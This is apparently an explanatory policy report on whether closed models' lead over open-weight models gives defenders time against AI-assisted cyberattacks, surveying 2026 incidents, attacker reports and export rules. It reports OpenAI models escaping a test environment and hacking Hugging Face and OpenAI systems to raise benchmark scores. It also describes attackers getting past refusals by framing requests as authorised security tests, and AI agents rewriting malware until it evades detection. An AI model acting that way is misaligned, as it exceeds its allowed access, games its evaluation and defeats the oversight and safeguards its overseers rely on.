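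At least one campaign caused damage. According to Between The Hacks' *Black October*, an attacker combined the PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, with a Linux flaw to take over 24 firewalls and a management server. Three of the systems were associated with a US government-affiliated environment. Amazon had detected attempts to exploit the PHP flaws starting on 17 October, four days before researchers made them public. Those early attackers may have found the flaws with AI too, or they may have obtained information about the fix.

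Other alarms led to less harm, which shows that counting critical flaws is a poor way to measure it. Attackers exploited a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression component, but Broadcom knew of no attacks using the VMware flaws it disclosed. The number of websites that use PHP also doesn't show how many were vulnerable, because some had already installed the fix and others had settings that blocked the attack.

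The best-documented use of AI in Black October was to find the PHP flaws so that developers could fix them. Neither account links the attacks on PHP to an open-weight model. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence had not sped up. Yang thinks this may be temporary, because AI might eventually install important patches without interrupting a website.

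Attackers were already quick before the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came out. Between January and June, they adopted newly published exploits within 48 hours in 88% of cases, according to the security company CrowdStrike, as reported by SiliconANGLE. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, so it can explain hardly any of that speed.

Incident responders, who investigate break-ins and remove intruders, were also under strain in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lambert cites. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, since more people were trying to fix the internet's flaws. On 2 December, Jones (2026) reported in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which profits from selling incident response, expected security teams to need structural changes to handle the workload. The extra work is a harm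 even when an attack fails, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or which models the attackers used.

### A theft and a week of outages

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's November article *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation found the hackers had spent months preparing, including through sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

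The tool belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's November article *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an open-weight model was involved. Lambert also warns against drawing strong conclusions from such thefts, since the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of them.

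The November outages seem to have had even less to do with attackers. Between 11 and 17 November, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had outages, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. According to the Associated Press' November article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

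The security agency's outage had one indirect connection to open-weight models. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This harm came from defending against AI, and open-weight models contributed only to the extent that they made the patching more urgent.

### Which models attackers use

Developers and security firms publish reports on attacks they have investigated, and closed models appear often in these reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. In another, suspected affiliates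 of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

The attackers in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which is some evidence that its controls on them worked. However, Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work.

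CrowdStrike studied four groups that attacked organisations between May and August, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article. One group used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to compromise at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, with one AI agent directing each attack and another carrying it out. A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia, relying mostly on Claude Opus 4.8.

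DeepSeek's models also appear in several espionage cases. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that used DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Code to rework exploits and write phishing pages. The attackers stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan system for citizens' complaints. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek against organisations in Asia. Palo Alto Networks' research team recorded a DeepSeek-driven agent targeting more than 460 systems, according to BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026). The last two reports may describe the same attacker.

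The largest claim about open-weight models comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm. It found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). DeepSeek is popular with these groups because it performs well and they can customise it. But the researchers couldn't always identify the model, and BigGo ファイナンス adds that Chinese attackers also use ChatGPT and Claude Code. The before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes, such as new orders from the state.

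In October, the security firm SOCRadar described a ransomware operation that targeted an estimated 62 organisations. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) explains that a person gave the AI instructions for each victim and approved every step. When the model refused, the person usually rewrote the request as an authorised security test instead of switching to another model.

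The table shows how investigators learned which models attackers had used.

| Attackers | Models | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian spies and ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Anthropic's investigations of its own users |
| Four groups studied by CrowdStrike | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Servers that the groups had left open |
| Spies who attacked Thailand and Afghanistan | Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 servers in Hong Kong, which held attackers' logs |
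| Ransomware affiliates studied by SOCRadar | Commercial models hosted on OpenRouter | A directory that the attackers had left exposed |

Few of these attackers needed anything like Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits. A CrowdStrike executive said the four groups had used AI to take advantage of preventable weaknesses quickly and at scale, without any new exploits. They nearly always used older models. In SOCRadar's case, the attack spread mainly through stolen passwords, and one reused password unlocked a victim's remote access, servers, backups and security software.

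These cases support Joshua Saxe's argument that moderately capable models are already enough for most computer crime. They also suggest why GLM-5.3 made little visible difference. Mowshowitz's prediction was about a sudden supply of new exploits, but many attackers don't need new exploits to get in.

### Why private use is hard to see

When an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, no provider has a record of it. A victim might find the malicious software or traces of the break-in, but these rarely reveal which model the attacker used.

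This makes the public record overstate the share of attacks that use closed models. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open-weight models that they run themselves. If investigators identify the model in 30 of the closed-model attacks and 5 of the open-weight ones, the record will show six times as many attacks with closed models.

Attackers who carelessly leave a server open allow a fairer comparison, because the server can expose the use of any model. Even by this measure, CrowdStrike's four groups had mostly used Claude. Closed models may have been the more common choice until August, at least among attackers who could get past their refusals. But people who take the trouble to run their own model may be better at hiding their servers.

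Some studies draw their evidence mainly from tools that run closed models, so they will mostly find closed models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed. The logs and sessions came from tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

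The names of products sold to criminals are not much help either. ThreatDown (2026), a report from a security vendor, found that most "criminal AI" is a disguised version of a mainstream model, resold access to one, or a fraud that takes the customer's money. These sellers rely on services from companies including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Even when a case names DeepSeek, the attacker may not have run a private copy, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models. If the attacker used that service, DeepSeek could have kept a record of the attack, and publishing the weights would have made less difference.

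Download counts indicate how widely models that don't refuse requests have spread, but not who uses them. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and Alger (2026) reports that people downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Those downloads don't measure misuse, because researchers, hobbyists and security teams also use such models, and one person can download the same model many times.

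Identifying the model is also a separate problem from identifying the attacker. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

### What three months can tell

The lack of a catastrophe since August is good evidence that a model like GLM-5.3 isn't enough by itself to let anyone quickly bring down large parts of the internet. The model's refusals were hardly an obstacle, since several developers published versions without them within days. Cost wasn't much of an obstacle for a well-funded group either, as Epoch AI's $1,000 Firefox attacks showed.

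The same three months are weak evidence about slower harm. CrowdStrike's cases from May to August became public on 21 October, between seven weeks and more than five months after they happened. With the same delay, attacks from September would become public between late October and late March. Some would never be linked to GLM-5.3 because there would be no record that it was used.

Attackers also need time to learn. In June, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how to get around GLM-5.2's refusals. But many of the AI-written exploits researchers had seen weren't very good, and few attackers had the skill to use AI on a massive scale. New tools could spread that skill quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to attack autonomously. The company reports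 that this method has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated.

An acceleration would be hard to see without counting attacks. Testing Lambert's claim would require comparing the number of successful break-ins before and after 28 August, adjusted for the flaws defenders fixed in the meantime. The closest figure is TeamT5's finding that attacks doubled, but it predates the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Without comparable figures for the autumn, GLM-5.3 may have changed almost nothing, or it may have helped with many ordinary break-ins that nobody has connected to it.

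### Open-weight models in defence

In the best-known case of defensive use, an open-weight model helped contain an attack by closed models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They were searching for information that would improve their scores on a hacking benchmark, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* adds that the models also hacked OpenAI's internal systems and that the episode lasted many weeks. OpenAI said no customer data was compromised.

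*China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) also reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain the intrusion. A hacked company that runs such a model on its own machines can keep evidence of the break-in private and avoid a provider's filters.

Some evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 suits this kind of work generally. Axios reported that the security company Graphistry found it about as good as leading US models at investigating attacks, and that another company, Semgrep, found the same for discovering vulnerabilities. These results matter to defenders who can't get trusted access to a closed model, and also to attackers, who can use a model's ability to find vulnerabilities just as easily.

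Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Lambert likewise thinks open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. Both sides can use an open-weight model. If only closed models could find flaws, defenders without access would depend on a few companies, while a criminal might still use one through a stolen account.

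Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. According to The Next Web, he says the industry shouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

The disagreement is about what happens once both attackers and defenders have the model. Hugging Face is close to the ideal user of an open-weight defence because it hosts AI models and has engineers who can run one at short notice, change the company's systems and check the results. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a hospital could do the same. The attackers in Argentina exploited preventable weaknesses, which a model could have helped the healthcare organisations find. But those organisations would have needed hardware to run the model, or money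 to rent some, and staff with time to fix what it found.

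## Can the gap be preserved, and should it be?

Governments and developers can probably lengthen the gap by weeks or months, but nothing they had tried by December 2026 seems able to preserve it for long. Some measures give defenders more time by delaying open-weight models, while others delay defenders too or only change who has access.

### Testing before the weights go out

A test provides extra time only if a bad result changes what the developer does. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for misuse to see how dangerous it could become, the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3, and Z.ai had security partners examine GLM-5.3. All three developers then published the weights.

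A test result can also go out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and a reviewer who saw that score in June might reasonably have approved the release. Two months later, Z.ai had raised the score to 54.4% by training the same model further, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training, but approving the release of a model's weights also means accepting whatever a skilled team can make from them.

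The US government reviews some models before release, but not open-weight ones. In August, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets them give the government a model for up to 30 days. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks.

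This may shorten the preparation window. If a review delays a closed model by a month, most defenders get it a month later, but the next open-weight model still arrives on schedule, so a four-month head start becomes three. Only the "trusted partners" who get early access avoid this loss, and the government hasn't said who they are. If the same 30-day delay applied to open-weight models instead, attackers would have to wait longer for them.

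### Delayed and staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also said it would reserve the model's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, a restriction it can enforce on its own service but not on downloaded copies.

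Staged release lengthens the window. The public loses little by it, and the developer loses some weeks of the wider use that other companies' hosting would bring. But two weeks is very short for the work defenders have to do. From May to November, open-source maintainers made about three fixes a day in response to Anthropic's reports. At that pace, they could make about 45 fixes in two weeks.

Giving users time to install the fixes would require a much longer delay. If a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch and half of organisations need another 87 days to install the patch, as figures from Anthropic and Moody's suggest, Z.ai would have had to wait until about 23 November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If that model is as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, waiting any longer would have protected nobody. A developer that delays alone can hold attackers back only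 until a rival publishes an equally capable model.

### Slowing the developers who follow

Limits on distillation and on chip exports work differently, because they aim to make open-weight models arrive later without taking anything from defenders.

Closed developers limit distillation by banning accounts, checking customers' identities and hiding their models' reasoning. It is very uncertain how much these measures could lengthen the lag. On the rough calculation given earlier, distillation could save a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power about seven months, so perfect enforcement would lengthen the lag by that much. Beren thinks distillation matters much less and would expect a far smaller effect.

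Enforcement is also far from perfect. Anthropic says MiniMax moved its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. No company can stop a laboratory from learning from open-weight models. Tighter monitoring also burdens honest customers, because catching distillation requires records like those Anthropic keeps on Fable users. It holds their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this policy has real drawbacks.

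There is a better case that chip controls have lengthened the lag. In AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. Epoch AI thinks the gap in ability has held steady because the gap in computing power has. But nobody can observe how long the lag would have been without the controls. Axios reported that in June David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still put the US lead at only six to nine months.

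The controls slow Chinese work on medicine as much as work on hacking, and take years to have their full effect. They may also encourage open releases, since a company that can't get enough chips to serve its customers gains more from letting others host its model. And they don't restrict US developers of open-weight models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware. Anyone cut off from Chinese models could use Nemotron instead, or Amazon's stronger Ergo.

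### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer, though its other models stayed available.

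The government has not published the order, so the fullest first-hand account is the statement from Anthropic, the company it targeted. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) attributes the letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

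The directive's likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls this directive's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

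Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix the flaws, and a demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same ones. The administration blamed the company. A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Outsiders can't determine which account is right without seeing the order or the evidence behind it.

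Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later. The order can't have prompted the release, since no one trains a model in four days, and GLM-5.2 was no substitute for Mythos 5, because at hacking it only matched closed models from February. But the timing shows that such an order can cut off access to closed models without stopping people from downloading open-weight ones. A security team in Germany lost access to both of Anthropic's strongest models on Friday, and by Tuesday anyone in the world could download an unmonitored model that the order didn't cover.

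The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). They had lasted 18 days, about an eighth of the window between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Glasswing members who still had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it, so some defenders may have lost little. The order imposing the restrictions came ten days after Anthropic announced that about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries would join Glasswing.

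The order could have lengthened the window if criminals were already getting past Fable 5's safeguards, or if foreign laboratories were copying its answers. In either case, shutting the model off would have taken something away from attackers. But Anthropic said no tester had found a way around the safeguards that worked across a wide range of requests, and nobody has published evidence of serious misuse in those first days. From what is known, the order mostly took the models away from legitimate users. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for cutting each other off.

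Trusted access is the milder form of the same approach. It keeps the strongest model from most attackers and gives some defenders an early start. It doesn't delay open-weight models, so its benefit depends on who gets access and how quickly they use it.

### What the law asks of open releases

No US federal rule requires a developer to have a model tested before publishing its weights. The table shows how the main rules apply to open-weight developers in December 2026.

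| Rules | Status | What an open-weight developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| White House testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Nothing so far |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed by six companies | Signatories promise controls, audits and board oversight |
| EU AI Act | Law, including for foreign companies that supply the EU | Publish some information; assess and reduce risks if the model is powerful enough |
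| China's export catalogue | Draft, with temporary registration | Register certain transfers abroad; open releases get near-automatic licences |

The US position goes back to the government's 2025 AI plan, which let developers decide whether to publish weights, as Semafor reported. The testing framework keeps to this by exempting open models made by US companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Chinese open-weight models, which worry Washington most, also appear to be outside the framework. Officials told companies in August that they might include open models later, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The framework's text was still secret on 9 September, when a coalition asked President Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

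Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control in the public, two-page accord of 29 September: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Meta and Nvidia, which have both published model weights, signed it. None of the layers restricts publishing weights, and a company can't monitor a model that other people run on their own machines. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

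The EU AI Act is the only one of these that puts binding safety duties on open-weight developers. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the paperwork, but must still publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. It loses the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

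Some of these duties make little sense after an open release, because there is nothing left to secure. From August 2026, the Act also lets the European Commission fine developers and demand that they withdraw a model from the EU market, but a withdrawal doesn't remove the copies people already have. The Act's effect on the preparation window depends on whether developers do the testing before they publish, and whether a Chinese company would comply or stop offering its model in Europe.

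The threshold might also miss a dangerous model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter per token, so Z.ai would reach 10^25 operations after training on about 42 trillion tokens. The presumption would apply only if Z.ai trained on that many, and the number of training tokens has little to do with the model's skill at building exploits. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only case by case.

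### China's draft and open releases

China's draft, published on 16 October, proposes to control exports of 23 AI technologies. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), exporting a large model would require permission if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3 is far below it and would need permission only if it ranked in the top ten.

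The draft controls are lenient on open releases. They do not cover technology that is already public, which includes the weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Companies would get licences for new open-source releases almost as soon as they apply, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. The account behind that commentary has ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, as explained in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). It also reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases within a week of the announcement.

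For now, the draft barely delays open-weight models. It does give Beijing notice of each release and a chance to block one if it changes its mind. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The podcast Trivium China described Beijing and Washington as both putting pressure on these models, from opposite sides.

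The rules on hacking tools may matter more. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) covers both these proposals and the public release of GLM-5.3, which is good at such work. The controls would come too late for GLM-5.3, but they might apply to its successor. A general-purpose coding model can both write malicious code and find vulnerabilities, and nobody outside the ministries knows yet whether the rules would therefore cover it.

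The US was also considering a ban on Chinese models in July, according to Tom's Hardware. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using GLM-5.3 for defence, as Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, but criminals would keep the copies they had already downloaded. As a protection against hacking, it is the measure under discussion that most clearly targets the wrong people. Officials may have other reasons for it, such as competition with China or fear of hidden flaws in the models.

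### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can argue that if a developer publishes weights that turn out to be dangerous, nobody can correct the mistake, whereas holding back harmless ones only makes users wait some months for a cheaper model.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that the most capable model isn't necessarily the most dangerous, according to The Next Web. His organisation couldn't finish its hacking tests on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, while the somewhat weaker GLM-5.2 refused nothing. He concludes that the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all.

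OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar warning three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. He wrote that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Brockman objects to releasing models with advanced hacking skills, but OpenAI doesn't oppose open weights in general. It published gpt-oss, and The National (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was glad to see an industry letter supporting open weights.

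Anthropic's complaints about open weights used to centre on copying, but it now gives safety as its main concern. It also wants governments to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said so in its statement objecting to the June order, on the day that order subjected it to a crude version of this power. So it is at least not arguing only from convenience, although the same power over open-weight releases would fall hardest on its cheapest competitors.

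### The case for openness

Lambert thinks people overestimate how much a single capability helps an attacker. A real attacker with GLM-5.3's Firefox exploit would still have had to get people to visit the malicious page. An attack causes harm only if several steps succeed, and defenders can interrupt any of them. Lambert expects people to cope with the disruption, if imperfectly.

Z.ai's argument concerns who defends the world's software, since most of the volunteers who maintain much of it had no access to Mythos. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai announced an "Open Source Shield" to audit selected projects, give defenders access to the model and add code auditing to its programming product. Wagner described the plan as a Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics" that treats openness as an asset.

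All three parts of that plan would work without publishing the weights. Z.ai could give every maintainer a free account on its own service, watch for abuse and close criminals' accounts. Supporting wide access therefore doesn't necessarily mean supporting open weights. Open weights add independence from a service that can refuse a legitimate request or disappear overnight, as Fable 5 did.

Other companies base the argument on competition and control. In July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and CrowdStrike, signed the letter that Altman welcomed. The text posted by Microsoft (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which gave American engineers a shared foundation to build on. Many signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run downloaded models, and the model developers who signed already publish their weights.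 CrowdStrike's signature is more notable because the company investigates attacks that use these models, though a security company doesn't lose business when attacks increase.

### A lead to spend

Helen Toner and the UK's AI Security Institute treat closed models' lead as temporary, and as time for defenders to prepare. Toner would use that time to make society less vulnerable, because a capability gets harder to contain as training gets cheaper.

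Defenders used the last head start poorly. By November, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. This is at least as strong an argument against relying on delay as it is against relying on defenders. At about three fixes a day, an extra 30 days would have produced roughly 100 more fixes, while doubling the pace over the 143 days before GLM-5.3 would have produced more than 450. Funding maintainers and people to check reports could do more than any delay now on offer, and it doesn't require any foreign government's agreement.

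Delay still has some value, because organising more repair work takes time. In biology, where a new vaccine takes most of a year, faster work alone can't close the gap. Toner's position allows modest delays at the frontier, which only a few companies have to observe. It is least convincing where the defence doesn't exist yet, because the lead then gives defenders little more than a chance to start building it.

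### Whether one country can bind the supply

The three camps disagree partly about the factual question of whether one country's rules can change what people anywhere can download. If they can't, US restrictions would mainly reduce the number of American open-weight models, while the same Chinese ones would remain available.

The evidence so far favours those who doubt the gap can be preserved. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese, the June order didn't apply to them, and a voluntary US framework couldn't compel their developers even if it included open models. But only a handful of companies publish weights near the frontier. If the Chinese ones alone had withheld their weights, the lag in December would have been about twice as long.

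Beijing has some reason to want this. According to AsiaOne, the hacking ability of models like Mythos worries the Chinese government too, and in September the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. But Chinese companies depend on open releases to win users abroad, and the October draft specifically protects them. An agreement to delay the most dangerous releases by a few months seems possible, but stopping them would mean China giving up the part of the AI market where it leads.

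### Who gains more from wide access

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the task, though people on both sides often talk as if one must win in general. Software that investigates a break-in mostly helps the victim. A working browser exploit mostly helps an attacker, since a defender only needs to know where the flaw is to fix it. Finding vulnerabilities helps whoever acts first, which means defenders where updates are automatic and attackers almost everywhere else.

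A closed developer can set different rules on these tasks for different users, but an open-weight developer can't, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same skills. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, the model's skill at building exploits grew more than the company had intended. A developer that wants to equip small security teams may therefore be unable to avoid equipping criminals too.

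The Chinese commentary account makes the best point on the other side. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so with open weights many more researchers and governments can look for dangers and build tools against them. They don't need permission from the company they are checking. SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 are an example of this real gain for knowledge about AI. It does less for the hospital with old software, where nobody has time to install the updates.

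### How much concentrated power should count

If restriction worked perfectly, a few companies and the officials who supervise them would decide who may use the strongest tools for attack and defence. Some people would accept this for a few months at a time to prevent serious harm. Others consider it a serious harm in itself, and measuring the lag will not resolve that disagreement.

The second group can cite several US examples from 2026. One unpublished letter shut down a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. The framework's thresholds and list of trusted partners are secret, and officials presented it to only a handful of companies, as Nolan reports. Smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models because they look "government-approved". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de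 facto licensing regime" made in private.

Much of this is an objection to how the government has acted, and better laws could address it. Anthropic asks for a statutory process, and Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned". Published criteria and a right of appeal would make a repeat of June less likely, but a power company that defends its network with a closed model would still depend on someone else's decision to let it keep using the model.
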